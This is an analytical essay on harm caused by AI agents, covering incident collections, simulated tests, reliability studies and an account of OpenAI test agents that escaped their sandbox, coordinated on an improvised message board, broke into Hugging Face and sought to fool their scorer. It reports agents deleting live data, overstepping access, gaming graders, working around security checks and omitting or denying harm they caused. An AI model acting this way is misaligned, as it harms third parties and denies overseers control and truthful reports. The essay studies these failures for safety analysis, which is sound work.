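Individual stories can't show how often an attacker is involved, so several groups have collected reports in bulk. The most quoted figure comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products, including one for supervising agents. Its *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera's researchers started from 7,246 public records, including news reports, developers' discussions and incident database entries, and Cyera says they verified 344 cases of damage to organisations. But in a summary for programmers, Cyera describes the 188 as the cases that "hit production", meaning that they affected live systems. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, because accidents can also happen in test systems and attacks can affect live ones. Until Cyera explains which description is right, the figure can't support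 a claim about attackers.

Two academic-style collections of incidents have published rules, and their results differ widely. One of them, by Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University, contains 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an action chosen by the agent caused the harm. Of these, 72 did real damage outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of the 72 (86%) had no attacker. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections. AI models assigned the labels, and another model that relabelled the 72 agreed in 66 cases on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were attacks mislabelled as accidents, 56 of the 72 (78%) would have had no attacker.

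*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. It includes 92 failures without an adversary, 87 of which did real harm. It also covers robots, cars and cases where a person acted on an AI's advice. Counting only generative AI systems that acted themselves, as Wang and colleagues do, leaves 81 records of real harm. Adding up the published subtotals shows that 34 of these (42%) had no adversary.

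| Collection | Records | Records with real harm | Of those, without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 199 | 72 | 62 (86%) |
| Kumar and colleagues, generative systems that acted | 336 | 81 | 34 (42%) |
| Kumar and colleagues, everything | 487 | 184 | 87 (47%) |

Part of the gap probably arises because the two groups count slightly different cases. Wang and colleagues exclude cases in which the agent's owner was malicious, and they put ten campaigns against agents into a separate category. Kumar and colleagues count attacks observed in the wild, including misuse, alongside accidents. Their employer sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest. The 86% is more relevant to a well-meaning owner who wonders what might make an agent do damage, but the other collection gives reason not to generalize it to all agents.

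Neither figure is a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without harm. Kumar and colleagues point out that their counts depend on who publishes incidents. A single security researcher's website accounts for 75 of their 336 records. In the Texas collection, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. More people were using agents by then, and more journalists were looking for such stories, so the increase doesn't show that agents became more careless.

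Collections also miss many public cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identifies 695 cases in which agents failed people, drawn from two general databases of AI incidents. As a check, the study compared the databases' entries with "agent" in the title. One had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. The second database therefore had 30% of the first's entries. If it had the same share of all such cases, there were about 53, of which the two databases together had 30. The true number is probably higher, because both databases rely on the same press coverage and so should overlap more than independent searches would. Neither includes accidents that the agents' owners never mention, perhaps out of embarrassment.

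### Reckless or merely mistaken

Anthropic calls an action reckless when the model appears to ignore a stated or common-sense safety limit. The Replit and PocketOS deletions fit this description, but many other accidents don't, or don't clearly fit it. The agent broke an explicit rule from its user in only seven of the 72 harmful incidents in the Texas collection. The most common causes were acting on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database or folder (23 incidents), and taking a drastic step that would have needed approval in a human workplace (21).

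In one accident, an agent lost a user's files through a step that looked harmless. The files were in iCloud, Apple's online storage, and some of those on the computer were only placeholders for files kept online. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues recreated this case and gave it to two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, three times each. Both lost the files every time. The copies had passed the user's own check, so neither agent had an obvious warning.

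Wang and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions to find out what the agents had noticed. In 64 of them, the agent had already received output that revealed the danger, but it never named the danger before acting. The researchers also went back to the first harmful step in 208 harmful sessions and let the same model choose again, with one thing changed each time. In 53 sessions, a warning at least halved the harm whether it came early or late, so the agent had apparently never seen the danger. In 42, the model went ahead even when the warning appeared in the last output before the step.

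Those 42 sessions come closest to recklessness in Anthropic's sense, and 37 of them came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even here, "reckless" describes only what the model did when a warning was present, not whether it weighed the risk.

### What simulated tests measure

Developers test for such behaviour before they release a model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of simulated cases. At that rate, an agent that faced one comparable situation a day would have about a 53% chance of taking at least one destructive action in a year of 250 working days.

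Nobody knows how often real work presents a comparable situation. The rate that matters to users is a product:

accidents per task = share of tasks that contain a hazard × share of hazards that the agent turns into harm

A simulated test measures only the second factor, and only for the hazards that its designers included. If one task in 100 contained a hazard like those in Anthropic's test, Mythos Preview would cause three accidents per 100,000 tasks. A fleet performing ten million tasks a day would cause 300 accidents a day. If hazards were a hundred times rarer, it would cause three a day.

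Monitoring of real use measures something different. Anthropic reports flagged behaviour in under 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's completions, a rate at least 30 times lower than the April figure. Most completions in ordinary use give the model nothing to destroy, so the lower rate doesn't show that the newer model is 30 times safer.

Wang and colleagues' simulations produced far higher rates than Anthropic's, because each is built around a hazard that had already led to a report. They made 108 of them from 96 incidents. In the version of the Replit case, the user asks the agent to repair a search function during a code freeze. The project's notes mention that the tests share a database with the live site, and running the tests wipes 1,206 live records. For comparison, a control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. The effect of the hazard on a model is the difference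 between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without it)

In the Replit simulation, current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 without it. A news report can't establish this difference because it covers a single run, in which the hazard's effect can't be separated from everything else that happened.

These simulations allow a fairer comparison between companies than their system cards do, because all five models faced the same scenarios. Across all the incidents, differences between simulations explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between models only 2%. If two companies test their models on different scenarios, their percentages may therefore mostly reflect the scenarios. The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm for each model. The last column mainly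 covers prompt injection.

| Model | Incidents without an attacker | Incidents with planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna (OpenAI) | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 29% | 28% |

All five models did worse when there was no attacker than when an attacker had planted instructions, which suggests that accidents are not the easier problem. But the comparison overstates the models' security against attacks, because the planted instructions were fixed in advance and a real attacker would adapt. In 63 of the simulations, Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models, which is some sign of improvement.

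Wang and colleagues reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 simulations, but the five current models reproduced it in only 57. The rest of the 89% needed older or weaker models, or changes to the simulation, such as more turns for the agent or a product detail that the original report had left out. Twelve simulations never reproduced the harm. Seven of those were of destructive actions or accidents in cloud systems, and the reports on them describe the command that did the damage but little of the session that led to it. An agent in a simulation starts fresh with a short task, whereas the OpenClaw assistant went wrong because its conversation had grown too long for it to keep its instructions.

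A few runs without a failure don't rule out a high failure rate. When Wang and colleagues gave the Replit case to Codex and Claude Code in three sessions each, both asked for permission under the code freeze and neither deleted anything. Even if the two products fail equally often, six sessions without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 39%.

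## Whether the repair of ordinary bugs carries over to agents

Suppose a shop's agent clears test orders from the database every night, and one night it also deletes 4,000 real orders. If an ordinary program had done this, a programmer would find and correct the faulty line, and the shop could expect never to see that failure again. The objection to premise 2 depends on agents improving in much the same way. Ordinary programs improve when their failures occur often, people notice them and trace their causes, and the makers fix those causes permanently. Any of these conditions could fail for an agent, even if nobody attacked it.

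### Failures without a crash

A popular model works for many customers at once, so it meets rare situations far sooner than it would working for a single customer. This should help its makers find faults, as crash reports from a billion computers helped Microsoft. But it is hard to tell which agent failures have the same cause. Microsoft could group its crash reports because every crash happens at a definite place in the code. The shop's agent may have deleted real orders because the test orders had lost the prefix that its instructions described, while another agent wiped the wrong folder because two folders had similar names. Nobody can tell from the reports whether the same fault caused both failures.

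The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why the classical theory of reliability doesn't transfer directly to agents. An agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, so it has no fixed usage profile. The software and data around it keep changing. People also disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right result by unsafe means.

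Other researchers keep the classical definition and apply it to one usage profile at a time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of tasks drawn from a given profile without failing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) builds on that definition. Under it, the shop's agent and a travel company's agent can differ in reliability although both run the same model, and the maker's average over all customers may not match either one. The shop can't easily work out its own agent's reliability, because it has to estimate its usage profile from limited experience. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) raises the same problem for systems of several agents. Thirty nights without a mishap, for example, only support the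 conclusion that the failure rate is below about 10% a night.

People notice destructive mishaps, at least when they need the missing data, but the computer doesn't alert them. Windows can recognise and report a crash. When an agent deletes real orders, though, the database carries out a valid command and records a success. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites experiments in which silent failures and wrong tool calls occurred at "non-trivial rates". The agent's own report may also be unreliable, since models in Wang and colleagues' simulations sometimes left out or denied the harm they had done.

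### Which step, and why

The shop can usually find out which step did the damage, because the software that runs an agent can record every command. Researchers have built tools to help find that step in long runs that involve several agents. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes one called Famas, which replays a run many times and ranks the actions most likely to have caused the failure. Its evaluation measures whether Famas picks the right action, but not whether a repair based on that answer removes the fault.

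It is much harder to explain why the model issued that command. In a 2025 essay for readers who understand ordinary software but not AI, the blogger beyarkay argues that several things people have correctly learned about ordinary software are false for the models behind products like ChatGPT: that bugs come from mistakes in the code, that careful reading can find them, and that a fixed bug stays fixed. The essay appeared on LessWrong as *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* and on Hacker News as *Beliefs that are true for regular software but false when applied to AI*. *AI Is Not Software* (2024) had already warned against confusing the two.

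According to the essay, a model's bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of much of its training data, which nobody has read in full. FineWeb, a popular collection of training data, contains about 11.25 trillion words, which would take one person more than 85,000 years to read. So when a model makes a mistake, its makers can't look up the cause. They guess, and then train the model on more examples of the behaviour they want.

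beyarkay concedes that the claims about ordinary software break down for parallel programs and for systems spread over many machines. Amazon's outage in October 2025, in which two copies of a program got in each other's way, was a case of this kind. The claims about models are also a little too strong. In some of Wang and colleagues' simulations, a warning was enough to at least halve the harm. That gives a maker something to act on, although it doesn't explain why the model failed to look for the danger itself.

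### Retraining the model

In a July 2026 working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla attributes the difference to how people make the two kinds of system. Programmers write ordinary software as rules, and although they make mistakes, its behavior is largely predictable, especially in normal use. The developers of an AI model instead adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it behaves roughly as they want on the training examples. Its behavior on a new input remains uncertain, even if that input closely resembles a training example, and many models respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Rescorla concludes that a model can pass every test and still misbehave in use.

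Some of this is also true of ordinary software. CrowdStrike's program ran for five months before an update made it look for a 21st field and crash. But a programmer who reads that code can see which updates will cause the crash and check that a correction prevents it, whereas nobody can read a model's weights and see on which nights it will delete real orders. Rescorla's qualification about normal use matters because the objection to premise 2 is about normal use. If he is right, an agent's accidents lack the feature that makes ordinary bugs manageable when there is no attacker.

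Rescorla also argues that harmful actions and offensive replies are essentially the same problem. A model acts by writing text that the program around it runs as a command, so a wrongful deletion is also bad output. Companies have had limited success training models not to produce offensive output, and he expects harmful actions to be hard to prevent for the same reasons. He may be too pessimistic about deletions. People disagree about what is offensive, but nearly everyone agrees that an agent shouldn't erase a live database unasked, and a test can check whether it did.

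Retraining a model can also change more than the maker intends. If the shop complains and the maker trains the model to be more careful with deletions, the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other work, and the new version might refuse to clear the test orders at all. As an example of a correction that went too far, Rescorla cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" after attempts to make it less "woke". Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies retest reliability after each update, since the changes may not show up in accuracy scores.

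The shop is unlikely to retrain the model. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of how developers fix bugs in agents, found that repairs to data were less common than in other neural-network software, because people who build agents generally use a finished model without training it further. The model's maker decides whether to make the repair that would help every customer, and the shop's complaint about its 4,000 orders is one of many it receives.

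### New models and new work

beyarkay points out that a maker who retrains a model and sees no more bad behaviour knows only that the tested prompts no longer produce it. Another prompt might bring it back. Ordinary repairs need checking too, because a fix can introduce a new fault, as Adams found at IBM. Bishop and Bloomfield's theory can tolerate bad repairs, provided that the software stays in use long enough for people to find the new bugs.

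Models don't stay in use for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 in a similar time. In Bishop and Bloomfield's formula, the upper limit on a program's failure rate is inversely proportional to its hours of use. With steady use, a program that stays in service for five years ends up with a limit 12 times lower than one whose makers replace it every five months, if each replacement starts with as many new bugs as the last. This is a worst case for agents, because makers can reuse training data and tests, so a new model may well start with fewer faults. But customers can't assume that a repair to the old model has survived in the new one.

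Users also give agents riskier work as they come to trust them. An owner who has watched an agent clear test orders for six months without trouble may let it handle refunds as well. Suppose a new model causes harm in 0.1% of the tasks that contain a hazard, down from 0.3% for the old model, but owners respond by giving it riskier work, so that 4% of its tasks contain a hazard instead of 1%. Accidents then rise from 3 to 4 per 100,000 tasks.

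The figures are invented, but Willison's habits show how such a change could happen. He gives coding agents nearly unlimited rights on his computer because nothing has gone wrong so far. Ordinary programs also run under new conditions when people use them differently, but a payroll program, unlike an agent, can't start handling refunds just because someone asks it to.

### Repairs around the model

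Some of what went wrong at PocketOS had little to do with the model. The token was too powerful, and the deletion took effect at once. Railway has since added an undo window, which works the same way whichever model sends the command. The process resembled an ordinary bug fix, in that people noticed the failure and Railway's engineers found the gap and closed it within about a week.

The repairs available after an agent's accident differ in how well they survive a change of model.

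| Repair | Who can make it | What it does | Does it survive a change of model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model's maker | Makes many kinds of harmful step less likely | Not reliably, so the maker has to test again |
| A new written instruction | The agent's owner | Makes one kind of harmful step less likely | Not reliably, because another model may respond to it differently |
| Narrower access | The owner, if the host offers it | Blocks every step outside the permitted area | Yes |
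| Confirmation by a person | The owner or the host | Stops the steps that the person refuses | Yes, as long as people read what they approve |
| An undo period and separate backups | The host or the owner | Makes lost data recoverable, but not leaked data | Yes |

Rescorla recommends relying on limits of this kind. He advises people who build agents to assume that the model is as malicious as possible, so that the damage depends mainly on what the agent can access. The assumption covers attackers, dishonest model providers, plain errors and badly worded instructions. Security engineers would recognise the method, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an attacker will be behind an agent's next accident.

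The shop could follow this advice by giving its agent access only to a separate table of test orders, so that it could not delete real ones. An agent that pays refunds is harder to make safe, since it needs access to money. The owner can require a supervisor's approval for any refund above $500, but the agent can still wrongly pay out $400. Rescorla describes this as an unavoidable trade-off, since every added ability makes an agent both more useful and more dangerous. He also expects it to take years to reach an acceptable level of safety.

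Limits on access also protect only the people who set them up. A retrained model reaches all its users with the next release, whereas thousands of owners would each have to restrict their own agents. At Railway, the broadest token was the easiest to create. Safer defaults at hosting companies are therefore important, because one host's default protects many customers who never think about tokens.

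### Fifteen models in two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents have become more reliable, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The study, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, deliberately excluded attacks, so its results concern ordinary variation and accidental faults, the conditions that matter for the objection to premise 2. The group describes agents as unreliable "even without adversaries" in Princeton's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information.

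Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on 165 questions from GAIA, which people can answer fairly easily but which require browsing the web, reading files or running code. They also used airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service simulation, in which the agent changes bookings and pays refunds under written rules. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The study also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate faults, such as a tool that didn't respond.

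The researchers injected a fault into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. A failed call could be retried up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults, or about 2% of all calls, outlasted all three retries. This made the test milder than the 20% rate suggests, and most models scored close to the maximum. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble, and some models did noticeably worse.

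The study's overall score is the average of three parts: consistency, robustness to changes like these, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. Consistency includes a measure of whether the agent gets the same outcome each time. For each task the measure is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund and the agent approves it in three runs out of five. Then p is 0.6, and the score is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Five approvals would score 1, but so would five wrongful refusals, because the measure rewards repeating a result and not getting it right. The researchers then average over all the tasks.

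Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 20% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 71.5% accuracy and a consistency of 0.70. The weak agent scores well on consistency because it keeps failing the same tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would also be expected to score near 0.7 if it ran each task five times. At that success rate, the shop would have about three bad nights a month.

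Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, and Princeton's *Key Findings* describes the same contrast between structured and open-ended tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models gave better estimates of how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they hadn't become better at telling which tasks they would fail. That is a serious weakness in an agent with access to live data, because the shop's agent could know that it makes mistakes on 5% of nights and still not know which night to stop on.

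Rule violations on τ-bench, however, fell markedly in recent models, and each company's most capable models broke the fewest rules. One rule banned agents from cancelling, deleting or changing anything the customer had not asked for or confirmed, and breaking it is close to what went wrong at Replit and PocketOS. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score so that an average can't hide rare but severe harm. The headline finding of little progress therefore doesn't cover the behaviour that matters most for accidents.

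The study's safety score has a related weakness. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 10% of its tasks gets the same score as one that commits a severe violation in 2.5%, since both products are 0.025. The study also reports violations by severity, which is more useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe. But it has only 130 conversations per model, from five runs of each of 26 tasks. Even if the conversations were independent and none contained a severe violation, the true rate of severe violations could still be as high as 2.3%.

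Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their two sets of tasks represent a small part of what agents do. They used one agent program for each set and did not test commercial products such as Claude Code or Codex, which might behave differently. An AI model judged the violations and may have made mistakes. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. They also switched off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, which may have made those models look more consistent than they would be in practice.

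In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave reasons why they might be wrong about slow progress. If the trend at that time had continued in a straight line, agents would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For unsupervised, high-stakes work they want between 99.9% and 99.999%, and going from 90% to 99.999% would take four such steps. Anderson's k/t law for ordinary software gives their expectation some support, since under it every tenfold gain in reliability takes ten times as much testing.

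### Lower rates without a known cause

The best reply to beyarkay and Rescorla is that rule violations have fallen. A maker can make an accident rarer without finding its cause in the training data or proving that it can never happen again. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, too, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm less often than the other models tested on the same cases. The reliability of ordinary software is also a matter of failure rates rather than guarantees. Rescorla's point that misbehavior is always possible would hold even for a model that misbehaved once in a billion tasks, although nobody has shown that any current model comes close to that rate.

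But a lower rate in tests may be weak evidence that rare catastrophes have become less likely. Developers test for the hazards they know about, which are mostly the ones that have already caused accidents. In the program with 100 frequent bugs and a million rare ones, the failure rate fell a hundredfold while almost all the rare bugs remained. Similarly, if retraining mainly removes the common accidents, agents could stop destroying databases but still cause an explosion at a chemical plant.

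There is also a reason to expect a repair to help more in an agent than in the calendar program. Correcting the program's leap-year rule fixes no other bug, but retraining an agent changes many behaviours at once, and some of the unplanned changes may be improvements. A model that learns to check what it is about to delete might also check a sensor reading before it opens a chemical plant's vents. The evidence so far is mixed. The newest models break fewer rules, but some models in Wang and colleagues' simulations went ahead even when a warning appeared just before the harmful step. Developers could test this by leaving some kinds of hazard out of the training and checking whether accidents of those kinds also become rarer.

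## When an agent's accident takes the form of an attack

On 2 November 1988, a 23-year-old Cornell student named Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to measure the size of the network, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). A bug made the worm spread much faster than he had planned, and within hours it had overloaded some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. Morris thought about releasing a second worm to stop the first, but he had already lost control of the situation.

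The Morris worm fits neither "accident" nor "attack" as the table of terms defines them. Morris apparently intended no harm, but he built the worm to enter other people's machines through their weaknesses and to erase its tracks. As it spread, a Berkeley scientist warned on a bulletin board, "We are currently under attack." A Cornell commission later concluded that Morris probably hadn't intended the chaos, but that his design showed a "reckless disregard" for the consequences.

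The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the accident did some good because it prompted officials to set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon, which helped prepare for malicious attacks. The team began with four part-time workers, and the wider network of such teams took about 15 years to build.

In 1988 a person found the weaknesses, and his program only used them. In July 2026 AI agents did both.

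### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent tries to turn a known flaw in a program into a working break-in. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet anyway. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software and credentials that people had left exposed online, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

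Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

Willison's phrase "accidental attack" describes the event well. OpenAI calls the actions an unintended by-product of attempts to solve the tests, and its report also compares them to coordinated attacks by human intruders. Whether the attack was intended hardly mattered to Hugging Face during the break-in, because it had to find the intruder and lock it out either way.

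The best evidence of what the agents were trying to achieve comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

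Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which the test's makers had not planned. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the passing answer for any task without doing it. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the scorer worked. An AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It judged this to be the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR didn't have time to check the classifications and says that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

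Neither motive includes a wish to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack was also pointless, as far as METR could tell, because OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool, so the agents could have submitted their answers at the start.

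In that respect the break-in resembles the deletion at PocketOS, which may also have begun with a wrong guess. But the agents at OpenAI wrote that they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering, although it was probably taking part in the break-in. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one.

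OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that.

### Searching for a way to finish

Unlike chance, an attacker looks for weak points, and *AI safety mindset* argues that a machine can do the same without being hostile. A bridge engineer has to find one design that stays up, while a security engineer has to find a design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. The text claims that the designer of a smarter-than-human AI faces something like the security engineer's problem, because the system will search through possible actions for the one that best meets its goal, and the designer has to be sure that action is harmless.

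The text's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses whatever actions will bring it the most reward. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that programmers would teach it to behave by controlling its reward. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward signal from the programmers. According to the text, this would not be a malfunction, because AIXI would be doing what its design specifies. The agents at OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when they tried to tamper with their scorer.

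An agent with no interest in breaking rules can still end up breaking them. Suppose it tries one idea after another until its task is done, one idea in 100 crosses a limit, and every idea has a 20% chance of working. Then one success in 100 comes from crossing a limit. But if the task is impossible by permitted means, the other 99 in every 100 ideas never work, and every success comes from crossing a limit. The chance of trying an idea that crosses a limit also rises with the number of ideas tried, from about 10% for ten ideas to 95% for 300.

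OpenAI's figures fit this account. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

Training had made the problem worse. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and training rewarded it for a perfect result. OpenAI found that cheating and probing systems outside the task both became more common during training runs that contributed to the research model.

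A commenter on *AI safety mindset* disputes the comparison with an attacker, distinguishing a system that pursues its assigned aim too well from one that ends up with a different aim. The commenter accepts that designers should assume that a system built to maximise something might be very good at it, but finds it much more speculative to assume that training will produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter also objects that the text merely asserts that this problem resembles security. The break-in supports the first assumption. On the evidence so far, the agents were searching hard for a way to pass their test, and nothing METR reports suggests that they had a long-term aim of their own.

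Unlike an attacker, the agents also weren't looking for ways to do the most damage. An attacker who could erase the shop's customer records would do it the day before Christmas, when the damage would be greatest. An agent would erase them only if it expected this to help with its task, and would have no reason to prefer one day over another. But it would find useful weaknesses more often than it would by chance, and a weakness that gives access to a whole system is useful for many tasks.

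### What the agents did after repairs

*AI safety mindset* replies to the commenter that when designers rule out one bad solution, a system may turn to the nearest one they have not blocked. If agents do this, repairs will fail for the same reason they fail against attackers. OpenAI's account of the two months before the break-in can be used to test whether they do.

1. On 8 May an agent in training, whose task required files that it could not reach, tried to get onto the internet and failed.
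2. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other notes on a shared internal service, asking for missing files.
3. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team saw an instance of this and some of the notes.
4. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
5. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws that the agents had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July.
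6. From 8 July agents found another way to exchange notes, and then got onto the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

Judged by what made telephone exchanges reliable, the failures were frequent and people noticed some of them, but the repair lasted only about a day. Part of the reason was how people handled the incident. OpenAI says that the incident leaders had not understood the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

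The agents could find the new route without remembering the old one or resenting its loss. Some of them came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the notes and the internet access were available, so training may have passed the habit on. There were also many attempts. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new route, there was an 86% chance that at least one would find it, and one was enough because it could tell the others. Paddy, who needs only one bug in a large program, is in a similar position.

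The main reply is that agents like these are not trying to beat a particular defender. METR found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but describes these efforts as "fairly myopic". Agents would work around a check that blocked their next step, and METR did not see more sophisticated attempts to hide evidence, although its methods could have missed them. Agents rarely tried to deceive people. Greenblatt's (2026) summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes a typical example of the worst cases, in which an agent proposed a code change with a misleading description.

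The agents put up little resistance when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. One of the remaining agents attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its credential had stopped working. A human intruder would usually suspect that the defenders had locked them out. But this evidence is thin, because most of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not establish, and 700 agents with plenty of time left might have responded differently.

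The cases line up roughly as follows.

| Case | Did anyone want the harm? | Who looked for weak points? | What happened after a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar that crashes on 29 February | No | Nobody | The fault would stay fixed |
| PocketOS | No sign of it | The agent, when it searched for a token | No report of an agent trying to get around it |
| The Morris worm | Probably not | Morris, in advance | The worm could not change its methods |
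| Hugging Face | No sign of it | The agents, for days | Agents had found another route after OpenAI's earlier repair |
| Cloned bank cards | Yes, for profit | The criminals | The criminals moved to American cash machines |

Most of the accidents that Wang and colleagues collected belong near the top of this table. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has not searched for anything, and nobody expects it to look for a way around a new undo window. The objection to premise 2 is strong for these accidents but weaker for an agent that has a blocked task, a large budget and broad access.

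OpenAI's test was also far from ordinary use. The company reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same tests can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, though this is OpenAI's figure for its own product.

### Aimed or random failures

If agents fail in a different way each time, the comparison with a determined attacker looks wrong for another reason. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and several universities and institutes, tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They divide a model's error into two parts:

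error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that the model repeats every time it attempts a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. The study defines error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model attempts a programming task ten times and its code passes the only test nine times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average error is 0.1. The average result is 0.9, so the bias is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the error-incoherence is 0.09 / 0.1 = 90%. A model whose code fails every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

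The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts per question. The tests covered science and general knowledge, programming, and how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. In all of these settings, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This also held when the researchers compared attempts at the same task that took more actions with those that took fewer, although average scores were similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, a trend the researchers call noisy.

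Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This inference would support the objection to premise 2, since an industrial accident involves no opponent.

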